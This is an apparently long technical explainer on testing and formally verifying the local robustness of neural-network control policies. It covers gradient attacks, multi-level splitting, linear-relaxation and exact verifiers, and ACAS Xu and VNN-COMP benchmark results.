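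The same analysis covers noise that is mostly random, where an attacker looks for the worst perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions. The factor then falls to √(d/m), so an attacker with 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only 10 times the minimum. In tests on four image classifiers, with subspaces from the full space down to 1% of the dimensions, the average perturbation needed was within 10% of this formula. A sensor fault that someone partly controls can therefore be much more dangerous than pure noise.

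These results are about labels, and they measure perturbations by Euclidean length instead of the largest change in any input. But control policies show a similar gap. Zhang and colleagues perturbed the humanoid's observations at each step, within a box of radius 0.075. A policy trained in the ordinary way scored about 5,650 points per episode under random perturbations, no worse than the 5,270 it scored without any. Its score fell to about 1,140 when a directed search chose the perturbations from the same box.

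### Searching along the gradient

That directed search was the maximal action difference attack, which looks for the state in the box whose output distribution has the largest KL divergence from the reference. The search starts near the reference state. It repeatedly computes the gradient of the divergence with respect to the state and takes a step in the direction that increases the divergence, moving back to the edge of the box if the step leaves it.

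The divergence has its minimum, zero, at the reference state, so its gradient there is also zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to gradient search.

*Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* replaces KL with the Bhattacharyya distance,

−ln(sum over a of √(P(a) · Q(a))),

with an integral in place of the sum when actions are continuous. The attack, called DAPGD, starts from a slightly noisy copy of the reference state. At each step it moves every input by a fixed amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. On a task in which a simulated car had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, DAPGD lowered the average reward from 26.0 to 20.0. A standard gradient attack that compared single sampled actions, with the same 100 steps, lowered it to 23.0.

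The paper also reports that attacks using the Bhattacharyya distance did more damage than attacks using KL divergence. This is puzzling if the policy is Gaussian with a fixed covariance, because the Bhattacharyya distance is then a quarter of the KL divergence. The gradients therefore have the same signs, and the two attacks take identical steps from the same starting point. The advantage would have to come from a covariance that varies with the state, from the implementation, or from chance.

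Both attacks are still used as baselines, for example in *CIVA* (2026), which attacks agents that act on video frames. The paper's pseudocode for DAPGD starts the search at the unperturbed frame, where the gradient is zero, so in exact arithmetic the search would never move. Rounding errors may move it in practice, but an attack could fail for reasons unrelated to the policy's robustness.

Gradient search fails on policy B even from a noisy start. The policy's z depends only on S = x₁ + x₂. It stays at 1 while S is negative, rises to 1.5 as S goes from 0 to 0.5, remains at exactly 1.5 until S reaches 1.9, and then drops steeply. Scaled to the size of the box, DAPGD's published settings move each input by about 0.08 per step. About half of the noisy starts have a negative S, where the gradient is zero, so the search never leaves its starting point. From the other half, the search moves S past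 0.5 in four steps and stops there, at a distance of 0.087, below the threshold of 0.1. A different distance measure would not help, because with two actions every such measure depends on the state only through z, which is flat wherever the search stops.

Many random restarts would not help much either. With small steps, gradient ascent reaches the corner only from a start where S is above about 1.9125. Such starts cover 0.096% of the square, while the violations themselves cover 0.072%, and each restart takes several evaluations of the network instead of one. With added noise, the search becomes a random walk on the flat stretch and can reach the corner by chance. A single step of size 1 from just above S = 0 would land exactly on the corner and find the violation there, but the same step would skip over a violation halfway along.

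Policy B is an extreme case because its output is perfectly flat. Where the gradient is small but not zero, an attack that uses only the gradient's sign still takes a full step. Even so, one failed attack on a trained policy is weak evidence that the policy is robust. On a simulated walker, Zhang and colleagues found that the maximal action difference attack left the average reward at 4,469, almost the same as the 4,480 under random noise. Another of their attacks, which learns what reward each action leads to and looks for a perturbation that triggers a low-reward action, lowered the average to 914.

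A violation proves that the policy is not robust in the region being checked, whether an attack or a random draw finds it. But an attack that finds nothing doesn't bound the violation probability, as random sampling can, because the states it visits are not independent draws from the sampling distribution. It is sensible to run both attacks and random sampling.

### Multi-level splitting

Adaptive multi-level splitting keeps the sampling distribution but concentrates the effort on states that are close to violating the property. Statisticians and physicists developed the idea for rare events, and Webb and colleagues adapted it to neural networks. Each state's score is again its distance minus δ, so violations score above zero. With uniform sampling, the method works as follows:

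1. Draw N states from the neighbourhood and compute their scores.
2. Set a level at the score that the top tenth of the states reach, or at zero if that score is positive.
3. Record the fraction of states at or above the level, discard the rest, and copy survivors at random until there are N states again.
4. Move each copy through a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the neighbourhood or takes the score below the level.
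5. Compute the new scores and return to step 2, until the level reaches zero.

The random steps spread the copies out, so that they approximate a fresh sample from the part of the neighbourhood above the level. Each recorded fraction then estimates the chance of reaching one level given that a state has reached the level before it. The product of the fractions estimates the violation probability:

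P(score ≥ 0) = product over k of P(score ≥ Lₖ | score ≥ Lₖ₋₁),

where L₀ is −∞ and the last level is zero.

If the violation probability is 10⁻⁸, the method needs about eight levels, each with a fraction near one in ten, which is easy to estimate. With 10,000 states and 1,000 random steps per state at each level, it evaluates the network about 80 million times. Plain sampling would need about 10 billion draws to estimate the probability to within roughly 10%.

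If there are no violations, the level never reaches zero and the running product keeps shrinking. Webb and colleagues stop once the product falls below a preset minimum (about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ in one experiment) and report a probability of zero. This zero means that the estimate fell below the minimum, and is neither a proof nor a confidence bound. The true probability may be larger if the random steps never reached an isolated patch of violations.

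One test of splitting used a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network was small enough that formal verification had already established that 172 of its 500 properties could be violated and 328 could not. Plain sampling with 10¹⁰ draws per property missed 8 of the 172. Splitting found a violation for all 172, taking about 3 seconds per property, compared with about 3 minutes for plain sampling. Neither method reported a violation for any of the 328 properties that hold.

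Plain sampling did well here, finding 164 of 172, but the problem had only six inputs and the test used ten billion draws. Splitting should have a larger advantage on larger problems. Webb and colleagues ran it on an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, where an estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, compared with about an hour for 5 million plain draws. The two methods gave similar estimates wherever violations were common enough for plain sampling to find them. Splitting needed more random steps per level on harder problems. On small images of handwritten digits, 250 steps gave acceptable accuracy, but colour images with about four times as many inputs needed more.

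Splitting depends on scores that rise on the way to a violation. The theory behind it assumes that the score has a continuous distribution, with no single value shared by a sizeable part of the neighbourhood. Policy B breaks this assumption because 28% of the square has the same score. The first level equals that score. In the next round, the top tenth of the states have that score again, so the level doesn't rise, the recorded fraction is 1, and the running product stays at about 0.28. The procedure described above would never reach either stopping point.

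In two dimensions this hardly matters, since 10,000 initial draws would contain about seven violations anyway. In the ten-input version they would contain none. A score computed from the network's output cannot guide a search across a region where that output is constant. A method that reads the weights can use the values inside the network, which still change there. The quantity x₁ + x₂ − 1.9 keeps rising towards zero, even though the ReLU applied to it still returns zero.

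In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimate how likely a random text is to make a small language model choose a particular next token, for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Earlier methods that searched over the text itself often found no such text and returned an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu instead run splitting on the model's final-layer activations. They use gradients to guide the random steps, an improvement that Webb and colleagues had suggested for their own method.

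The new method's estimates were more accurate than those of the best earlier method in models with one and four layers, and the two were nearly tied at two layers. The earlier method can still be the better choice when underestimates are much worse than overestimates, as in a safety audit, because it tends to overestimate. The new method also samples from a fitted model of the activations, so its accuracy depends on how good that fit is.

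### When a small violation probability is good enough

An engineer could reasonably argue, as Mangal, Nori and Orso do, that very rare violations are acceptable. Webb and colleagues add that it may be impossible to get a network with no violations. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) takes a similar view of training, treating robustness to most perturbations as a middle ground between average and worst-case performance.

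The reply is sound when errors really are random. If a million vehicles ran the ten-input version of policy B, each making ten decisions a second near the reference state with fresh, independent uniform errors every time, the whole fleet would average one violation in nearly two million years, which is too rare to justify rejecting the controller.

However, the calculation depends heavily on the sensor errors being independent. If all ten sensors always err by the same amount, the violation probability rises to about 0.4%, and each vehicle meets a violation about every 26 seconds. The smaller a probability is, the less likely anyone is to have the data to support the sampling distribution behind it. Large deployments can also make very unlikely events nearly certain, as Parulekar and Liu point out. In the same fleet, a violation probability of 10⁻⁹ would mean a violation every 100 seconds.

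The reply fails against an adversary. Webb and colleagues accept that their measure may then be the wrong one, and that the distance to the nearest violation may matter more than how common violations are. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about training in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*. They argue that ordinary policies are weak under attack because their training objectives average errors, and that robustness requires making the largest error small.

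Trained image classifiers can be robust to most random perturbations without being robust to the worst case. According to *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), work from 2021 found that adding random perturbations during training makes violations rarer but leaves almost no worst-case robustness. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 models. Training against worst-case perturbations usually improved both kinds of robustness but reduced accuracy on clean images somewhat. The methods aimed at random perturbations kept more of that accuracy but lost worst-case robustness.

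## How formal verification proves the property

A run of 1,000 random draws misses policy B's violations about half the time, and most gradient searches stop before reaching them. A formal verifier instead uses the network's weights to analyse every state in the neighbourhood at once, so its result doesn't depend on which states happen to be tested.

Verifiers take the negated property as a query about whether any state in B(s, ε) gives a forbidden output. For local robustness, an output distribution is forbidden if it differs from π(·|s) by more than δ. For policies A and B, the query is whether any x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1 make z less than 0.537 or greater than 1.593.

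Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, wrote queries of this kind for a small wheeled robot. Its policy has nine inputs (seven laser distance readings, plus the angle and distance to the target) and three actions. With one query, they checked whether the robot could face an obstacle, with at least one side free, and still choose "forward". They had trained 780 policies, all with success rates of at least 96% in training, and used the queries to find the flawed ones.

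### Proven, counterexample or unknown

A verifier returns one of three answers. "Proven" means that no state in the neighbourhood gives a forbidden output. "Counterexample" means that at least one state does, and the verifier returns that state. "Unknown" means that the method could not decide or ran out of time. The literature calls a query "satisfiable" (SAT) if it has a counterexample and "unsatisfiable" (UNSAT) if it has none, so the desired result, "proven", corresponds to UNSAT.

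A sound verifier never returns "proven" for a false property. Even a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A program that tries 1,000 random states and returns "proven" if it finds no violation is not sound, because it can pass policy B. A complete verifier always determines correctly whether the property holds, given enough time. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) divides verification methods into complete and incomplete ones. Constraint-based methods are complete and solve the query exactly. Abstraction-based methods are incomplete. They run the network on a whole set of inputs at once and compute an over-approximation of its outputs.

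With an over-approximation, the property holds if the computed set contains no forbidden output. If the set contains both allowed and forbidden outputs, the answer is unknown, because the network may never produce the forbidden ones.

The scoring of the field's annual competition reflects how much soundness matters. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and none for "unknown", and loses 150 for a wrong one. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce an input that shows it.

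### Interval bounds

The simplest abstraction keeps a lowest and a highest possible value for every number in the network, and updates them layer by layer. Write S for x₁ + x₂, so that policy A computes

z = 1 + ReLU(S) − ReLU(S − 0.5).

In the square, S lies between −2 and 2. ReLU(S) therefore lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(S − 0.5) between 0 and 1.5. The lowest possible z combines the smallest value of ReLU(S) with the largest value of ReLU(S − 0.5), and the highest possible z does the opposite:

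1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5 and 1 + 2 − 0 = 3.

The interval [−0.5, 3] is too wide to prove anything useful. It includes negative values of z, for which "continue" would be the more probable action, and it extends far beyond both ends of the allowed range.

The bounds are loose because interval arithmetic treats the two ReLUs as independent, even though both depend on the same S. The value −0.5 would require S to be at most 0 and equal to 2 at the same time. Interval bounds take only about as much computation as two forward passes, though, so trying them first adds little work for a verifier.

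### Linear relaxation

A linear relaxation keeps the dependence on the inputs by bounding each ReLU between straight lines. Suppose the input u of a ReLU lies between l and h. No approximation is needed if l is at least 0, since the ReLU is then active and equals u, or if h is at most 0, since it is then inactive and equals 0.

If l is negative and h positive, the ReLU is unstable. Its graph runs flat from (l, 0) to the origin and then rises to (h, h). The graph is convex, so the straight line between its two ends lies on or above it:

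ReLU(u) ≤ h(u − l)/(h − l).

Two lines bound the ReLU from below: ReLU(u) ≥ 0 and ReLU(u) ≥ u. These lines and the upper one enclose a triangle that contains the graph. To get a single lower line, the verifier can use ReLU(u) ≥ αu for any slope α between 0 and 1.

In policy A, both ReLUs are unstable. The upper lines are

- ReLU(S) ≤ 0.5S + 1
- ReLU(S − 0.5) ≤ 0.375S + 0.75

For a lower bound on z, the verifier uses the lower line for ReLU(S), which enters with a plus sign, and the upper line for ReLU(S − 0.5), which enters with a minus sign:

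z ≥ 1 + αS − (0.375S + 0.75) = 0.25 + (α − 0.375)S.

The result depends on the slope. With α = 0, the lowest value over the square is −0.5, the same as the interval bound. With α = 1 it is −1, which is even worse. With α = 0.375 the S terms cancel, and z ≥ 0.25 everywhere. The upper bound works the same way with a slope α′ for ReLU(S − 0.5):

z ≤ 1 + (0.5S + 1) − α′(S − 0.5) = 2 + 0.5α′ + (0.5 − α′)S.

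The best choice is α′ = 0.5, which gives z ≤ 2.25.

The bounds [0.25, 2.25] on z prove that "brake" remains the more probable action everywhere in the square, because z stays positive. They don't prove that the distance stays within 0.1, because at z = 2.25 the braking probability would be 0.905, a distance of 0.174 from the reference.

In a deeper network, the verifier works backwards from the output. It replaces each unstable ReLU with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the coefficient in front of it, until only the inputs remain. Everett describes this procedure under the name CROWN. Its result is a linear function c·x + b that never exceeds the true output, and the minimum of such a function over a box centred on s has a closed form:

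c·s + b − ε · (sum of |cᵢ|).

An extension, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor search loosens the bound but never makes it invalid.

Linear bounds also get looser as the box grows. For policy A and any ε between 0.25 and 1, the best linear bounds on z are 1.25 − ε and 1.25 + ε. These bounds alone are enough to prove the property up to ε ≈ 0.343, although the property holds on the whole square.

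### Splitting into cases

The remaining error comes from the unstable ReLUs, and a verifier can remove it by treating their active and inactive cases separately. For policy A, one split at S = 0.5 is enough, because ReLU(S − 0.5) becomes active there.

Where S is at least 0.5, both ReLUs are active, so z = 1 + S − (S − 0.5) = 1.5 exactly. The linear form keeps the S terms, so they cancel. Interval bounds on this half would still give only [0, 3].

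Where S is at most 0.5, ReLU(S − 0.5) is zero and z = 1 + ReLU(S). ReLU(S) lies between 0 and 0.5, so z lies between 1 and 1.5.

The two cases cover the whole square, so z is always in [1, 1.5]. The braking probability therefore stays between 0.731 and 0.818, and the largest distance is about 0.087. This proves that policy A is locally robust at δ = 0.1 for all of the infinitely many states in the square.

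| Method on policy A | Bounds on z | Largest possible distance | "Brake" stays on top | Distance within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [−0.5, 3] | 0.354 | unknown | unknown |
| Linear relaxation | [0.25, 2.25] | 0.174 | proven | unknown |
| Linear relaxation, one split | [1, 1.5] | 0.087 | proven | proven |

Policy B subtracts a further 40 · ReLU(S − 1.9). Where S is at most 0.5, this term is zero and the bounds for policy A still hold. Where S is greater than 0.5, z = 1.5 − 40 · ReLU(S − 1.9). Since S can't exceed 2, the ReLU is at most 0.1 and z is at least −2.5. The verifier then runs the policy at the state where the bound is lowest, the corner (1, 1), and gets exactly z = −2.5. The distance there is 0.655, so the corner is a counterexample.

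In two dimensions, the linear bound has its minimum at this corner before any split. In the ten-input version of policy B, the minimum is initially elsewhere because the relaxation allows z to fall to −5.75 at S = 0, where the true value is 1, so the verifier needs the split. After the split, the lowest bound is again −2.5, at the corner where every input is 1. Random sampling has practically no chance of finding the violations there.

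### Exact solvers

An exact solver treats the whole network as a system of constraints. The weighted sums are linear equations, which standard algorithms solve quickly even in large numbers. The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. For y = ReLU(u), the constraint is a choice between two linear cases:

(u ≥ 0 and y = u) or (u ≤ 0 and y = 0).

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combines a search over either-or choices, here whether each ReLU is active or inactive, with a solver for the linear part. A naive SMT solver may have to try all 2ⁿ combinations for n ReLUs.

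*Reluplex* delays these choices. It gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and starts by solving the linear constraints as if the two were unrelated. If the solution gives a ReLU an output that doesn't match its input, the solver changes one of the two variables to make them match. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repairing it five times.

On policy A, the query z ≥ 1.6 shows why both steps are useful. It requires the output of ReLU(S) to exceed the output of ReLU(S − 0.5) by at least 0.6. The solver might start with S = 0 and outputs of 0.6 and 0, which satisfy the linear constraints but violate ReLU(S). Raising S to 0.6 fixes this, but the output of ReLU(S − 0.5) should then be 0.1, and correcting it lowers z to 1.5. Raising the output of ReLU(S) to bring z back to 1.6 violates ReLU(S) again, and the repairs repeat. Eventually the solver splits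 on ReLU(S − 0.5). The active case gives z = 1.5 and the inactive case gives z ≤ 1.5, so no state satisfies the query.

Mixed-integer programming, or MIP, encodes the choice with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. Given bounds l and h on u, four linear inequalities describe the ReLU exactly:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ u
- y ≤ h·a
- y ≤ u − l(1 − a)

The inequalities force y = u when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, they describe the triangle of the linear relaxation. A MIP solver starts with this relaxed problem and then fixes the a variables at 0 or 1 one at a time. Tight bounds l and h make the triangle smaller, so computing good bounds first can greatly reduce the solver's computation.

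For policy A, the encoding has two such variables, which have four combinations of values. One combination is impossible because ReLU(S − 0.5) can't be active while ReLU(S) is inactive. In the other three, z stays between 1 and 1.5, the same range the single split gave.

### Why the problem is NP-hard

No known method avoids exponential time on every network, and probably none exists. *Reluplex* shows that finding a violating input is NP-complete by turning 3-SAT, a known hard problem, into a network. The task in 3-SAT is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r".

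The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes "not x" as 1 − x. For a clause with the three terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, it computes

1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The output adds up the clauses, and the query asks whether the sum can equal the number of clauses.

Each input can take any value between 0 and 1, so the construction must also force it to be either 0 or 1. The paper does this by requiring ReLU(e − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + e), for a small number e, to lie between 0 and e. As printed, the condition doesn't work, because the expression is 0 at x = 0.5 and so that value is allowed. Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be 0 fixes this, because that expression equals the smaller of x and 1 − x, which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1.

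A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which few computer scientists believe is possible. Checking a proposed counterexample takes one forward pass, but proving that none exists may require ruling out a huge number of cases.

This is a worst-case result, and small neighbourhoods are often much easier to verify. In a small box, most ReLUs stay either active or inactive, so the verifier can replace them with linear functions. In experiments on networks with 300 ReLUs, *Reluplex* found that splitting about 10% of them was often enough to settle the rest.

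### Branch and bound with linear bounds

The leading tools combine cheap bounds with splitting. The procedure, branch and bound, works as follows:

1. Compute linear bounds on the output for the whole neighbourhood. If they exclude every forbidden output, return "proven".
2. Look for a violation, for instance at the state where the bound is worst. If the policy really violates the property there, return the counterexample.
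3. Otherwise split the problem in two, by cutting the range of an input or by fixing an unstable ReLU as active in one half and inactive in the other.
4. Bound each half, discard those that the bounds prove, and keep splitting the rest.

The number of cases a verifier must check depends on whether it splits inputs or ReLUs. With the same linear bounds, splitting on ReLU(S − 0.5) proves policy A robust in two cases, while halving one input at a time takes eight boxes, because the useful cut is diagonal and boxes can only approximate it. Splitting inputs can still suit a policy with five inputs and hundreds of ReLUs, since it has few inputs to cut. PyRAT, a French verifier that came third in the 2025 competition, splits inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

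Splitting on a ReLU usually produces halves that are not boxes, so the closed-form minimum no longer applies directly. For policy A, in the half where S is at most 0.5, ReLU(S) ≤ 0.2S + 0.4, so z ≤ 1.4 + 0.2S. The box formula maximises this bound over the whole square and gives 1.8, at a corner outside this half. Because 1.8 is above 1.593, the verifier would have to keep splitting.

The β-CROWN algorithm solves this by adding a multiple of the split condition to the bound. Since 0.5 − S is at least 0 on this half,

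z ≤ 1.4 + 0.2S + β(0.5 − S) for every β ≥ 0.

With β = 0.2, the S terms cancel and the bound is 1.5, which is exact. As with the slopes, any permitted value of β gives a sound bound, so the verifier can use gradient methods to search for a good value and stop at any time.

The tool α,β-CROWN combines optimised slopes, these multipliers and branch and bound, and computes the bounds on graphics processors. On smaller networks it can also pass its bounds to a MIP solver. It won the 2025 competition, ahead of six other ranked tools. Kaulen and colleagues reproduce its developers' description of a new technique that discards parts of a subproblem already known to be safe. The developers report that it cut the running time by more than half on one family of control problems.

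Marzari and colleagues note that bound-based methods are complete only if they branch exhaustively or use linear programming solvers for the remaining cases. Once every ReLU in a case is fixed as active or inactive, the network is linear there and the property can be checked exactly. However, the number of cases can grow exponentially before that point.

### Encoding a threshold on distributions

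Most verifiers take queries written as linear conditions on the network's raw scores, but local robustness is defined here in terms of probabilities. How to convert the probability condition into conditions on the scores depends on the type of policy.

Proving that the top action stays the same is the easy case, because softmax never changes the order of the scores. If a* is the top action at the reference state, the verifier has to prove that a* keeps a higher score than every other action, which gives K − 1 linear conditions for K actions.

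**Two actions.** The braking probability rises with z, so each limit on the probability gives a limit on z. If the reference probability is p, a total variation distance of at most δ means z lies between ln((p − δ)/(1 − p + δ)) and ln((p + δ)/(1 − p − δ)). These formulas give the limits 0.537 and 1.593. If p − δ is 0 or less, there is no lower limit, and if p + δ is 1 or more, there is no upper limit.

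**More than two actions.** Each probability now depends on all the scores, so the threshold no longer reduces exactly to a few linear conditions. There is a simple sufficient condition. Let r be the largest amount by which the difference between any two scores changes between s and s′. The odds of any set of actions, meaning its probability divided by the probability of all the others, then change by a factor of at most exp(r). From this it follows that

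TV(π(·|s), π(·|s′)) ≤ tanh(r/4).

A policy is robust for δ = 0.1 if no difference between two scores changes by more than 0.401. Checking this takes K(K − 1) linear conditions for K actions, or 20 for five actions and 306 for 18. The test can reject robust policies because it does not use the reference probabilities. For example, policy A's z changes by up to 0.5, so the test guarantees only that the distance is at most 0.124, although the true maximum is 0.087.

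A tighter method bounds the probabilities themselves. Since

π(a|s′) = 1 / (1 + sum over b ≠ a of exp(z_b − z_a)),

upper bounds on the differences z_b − z_a give a lower bound on the probability of a. The total variation distance equals the total probability lost by the actions that became less likely. Adding up the largest possible loss of each action therefore bounds it from above. For policy A this gives 0.087, the exact value. With many actions the sum may be too high, because it assumes that every action suffers its largest loss at the same state, and the verifier has to split further.

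**Gaussian policies with fixed covariance.** Only the mean changes with the state. Let m be the distance between the two means in units of the policy's own spread, so that the KL divergence is m²/2. The total variation distance is then

TV = 2Φ(m/2) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For δ = 0.1, m can be at most about 0.251. If the action is a single torque, the verifier has to prove that the mean stays within 0.251 standard deviations of its reference value, which is two linear conditions. Going through KL and Pinsker's inequality would allow only 0.2 standard deviations. With k independent action components, it is enough to keep the mean of each within 0.251/√k of its standard deviation. If the network also computes the covariance, the verifier needs bounds on that as well.

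### ACAS Xu and the first proofs

The standard test case for these methods is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored the manoeuvre advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 neural networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 hidden neurons and five inputs, which describe the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right) and selects the one with the lowest score.

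Engineers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but *Reluplex* (2017) argues that such tests can't establish that a continuous network has no faulty behaviour between the tested points. Its solver checked whether the advisory stays the same around five arbitrary inputs, at five radii each. It proved that the advisory does in 19 of these 25 cases and found counterexamples in the other six. Proof time rose steeply with the radius. At one input, a proof took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and about four hours for a radius of 0.1.

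The same researchers soon replaced the unchanged label with a threshold on the output, which is closer to the property studied here. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* calls an input robust if no advisory's score changes by more than a set amount anywhere in the neighbourhood. The negation is again a list of linear cases, in which some score rises or falls by at least that amount. They argued that this definition is better than an unchanged label because it also makes sense near the boundary between two advisories.

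They fixed the radius at 0.018 and tried three thresholds at five inputs. Three inputs were robust at a threshold of 0.01, four at 0.02 and all five at 0.03. For the first input, the solver found a counterexample in 5 seconds at 0.01 and in about two hours at 0.02. At 0.03 the proof took more than ten and a half hours on one machine, or about two and a half hours on five machines in parallel. The largest change in a score around that input must lie between 0.02 and 0.03, so the two slow runs were those with thresholds closest to the true value. Large violations are easy to find, and properties that hold by a wide margin are usually easy to prove.

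Modern tools answer many such questions within a short exercise. MathWorks' *Verify Local Robustness of ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a 2026 tutorial, takes an encounter in which another aircraft is 15,000 feet away, directly to the left, and the network advises a weak right turn. It keeps the geometry fixed and varies both aircraft's speeds:

| Range of both speeds | CROWN | α-CROWN | Search for a counterexample |
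|---|---|---|---|
| ±3% | verified | not needed | not needed |
| ±8% | unproven | verified | not needed |
| ±25% | not run | unproven | found on attempt 50 |

At 8%, CROWN could rule out both left turns but not "clear of conflict" or "strong right". Better slopes were enough to prove that the network is robust in this box. At 25%, the search found a state where the network advises "clear of conflict". The tutorial points out that this advice may well be correct, since a much slower aircraft may pose no threat. The network is not robust in the 25% box, but that box is probably too large to represent sensor error.

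### Runtimes on reinforcement-learning policies

ACAS Xu networks imitate a lookup table, but Marzari and colleagues also compared verifiers on policies for three reinforcement-learning tasks: CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) and Dubins rejoin (flying an aircraft into formation with another). All the policies were fully connected ReLU networks that choose from a finite list of actions, and the queries were about robustness to sensor noise at a single decision.

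For ACAS Xu, the 2026 comparison used the property that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit throughout a region of encounters where the other aircraft is distant and much slower. In 2017, *Reluplex* proved this for 41 of the 45 networks, taking about 2.7 hours each on average, and ran out of time on the other four. Many of the tools in the 2026 comparison performed similarly on this property.

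On the three reinforcement-learning tasks, methods that propagate bounds consistently outperformed exact solvers, and the gap widened as the number of queries grew. α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl, a toolbox that also relies on linear bounds, scaled well across the benchmarks. The survey attributes this to their tight relaxations and efficient choice of splits. The result is consistent with policy A, where a linear bound establishes the top action in one pass, while an exact solver would have to search for the same answer.

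The ranking of tools on these benchmarks may not hold for every robustness check. All the tools suit small, fully connected networks with discrete actions, and checking that the top action stays the same requires only K − 1 linear conditions. Checking a threshold on the whole distribution requires more conditions and tighter bounds, so verification relies more on splitting. The survey recommends bound-based methods for certifying the neighbourhoods of many states, and exact solvers for finding specific counterexamples to debug a policy.

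## Where formal verification fails

A formal verifier can fail to determine whether a policy is robust, either by returning "unknown" or by running out of time. It can also return "proven" for a policy that violates the threshold in deployment, because the proof covers only a mathematical model of the network and a chosen box of inputs. A misleading proof is more dangerous, because people tend to stop looking for violations once they have a proof.

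### Why a verifier may return no answer

Linear bounds are loose wherever a ReLU is unstable. The looseness grows with depth, because wide bounds on one layer leave more ReLUs unstable in the next. A larger input box also leaves more ReLUs unstable. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on handwritten-digit classifiers with 256 neurons per layer. At ε = 0.03, it timed out on 0.4% of the images with two layers, 7% with four and 15% with six. At ε = 0.05, the figures were 1.6%, 20% and 28%.

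Splitting removes the looseness, but n unstable ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. At a million combinations per second, a verifier would need about 18 minutes to check every combination for 30 unstable ReLUs, and about 36,500 years for 60. Good bounds rule out most combinations early, so real runs are usually far shorter.

Whether a verifier succeeds can depend on details of the network that don't affect the policy's behaviour. Replacing each input xᵢ of policy A with ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(−xᵢ) leaves its outputs unchanged but adds two ReLUs per input, all of them unstable in the square. ReluSplitter, a software tool, makes networks harder to verify in a similar way, also without changing their outputs. Kaulen and colleagues report that, on a benchmark built with it, α,β-CROWN decided 171 of 220 cases, PyRAT 77 and nnenum, another verifier, 24.

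Verifiers can also run out of memory. To bound each of 10,000 neurons by a linear function of an image with 150,528 values, a verifier needs about 1.5 billion coefficients for the lower bounds and as many for the upper bounds. Stored as 32-bit numbers, these take up about 12 gigabytes, half the memory of the largest graphics card available to tools in the 2025 competition. A tool can process the neurons in batches, but this takes longer. Branch and bound also has to store every unresolved case.

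Many networks contain operations that verifiers support poorly or not at all, so people who propose benchmarks often simplify their networks first. The vision transformers in the 2025 competition had only two or three layers and used batch normalisation instead of the usual layer normalisation. The tools couldn't handle a learned database index that selected among several small networks, so its proposers trained one larger network instead.

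A verifier also needs the network's weights, so a buyer with only remote access to a policy can't use one at all.

### What verifiers can decide today

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) gives the best evidence on scale. Each problem instance consists of a network in ONNX format, a property in the VNN-LIB language, and a time limit. Related instances form a benchmark, and their time limits may total at most six hours. The organisers run all tools on rented machines of equal cost. The 2025 edition had 25 benchmarks, 16 of them in the regular track, and ranked seven tools.

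A wrong answer loses 150 points and a correct one earns 10, so a tool gains from guessing only if it is right more than 93.75% of the time. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 instances, made up of four properties checked on all 45 networks and six more checked on one network each. The time limit is 116 seconds per instance. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum decided all 186, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. PyRAT decided 185, CORA 183, SobolBox 161 and NNV 110. When researchers first posed these problems, some took days and others never finished.

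For larger networks the results are mixed. The table gives the number of instances that α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, decided on some of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 153 of 180 |
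| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

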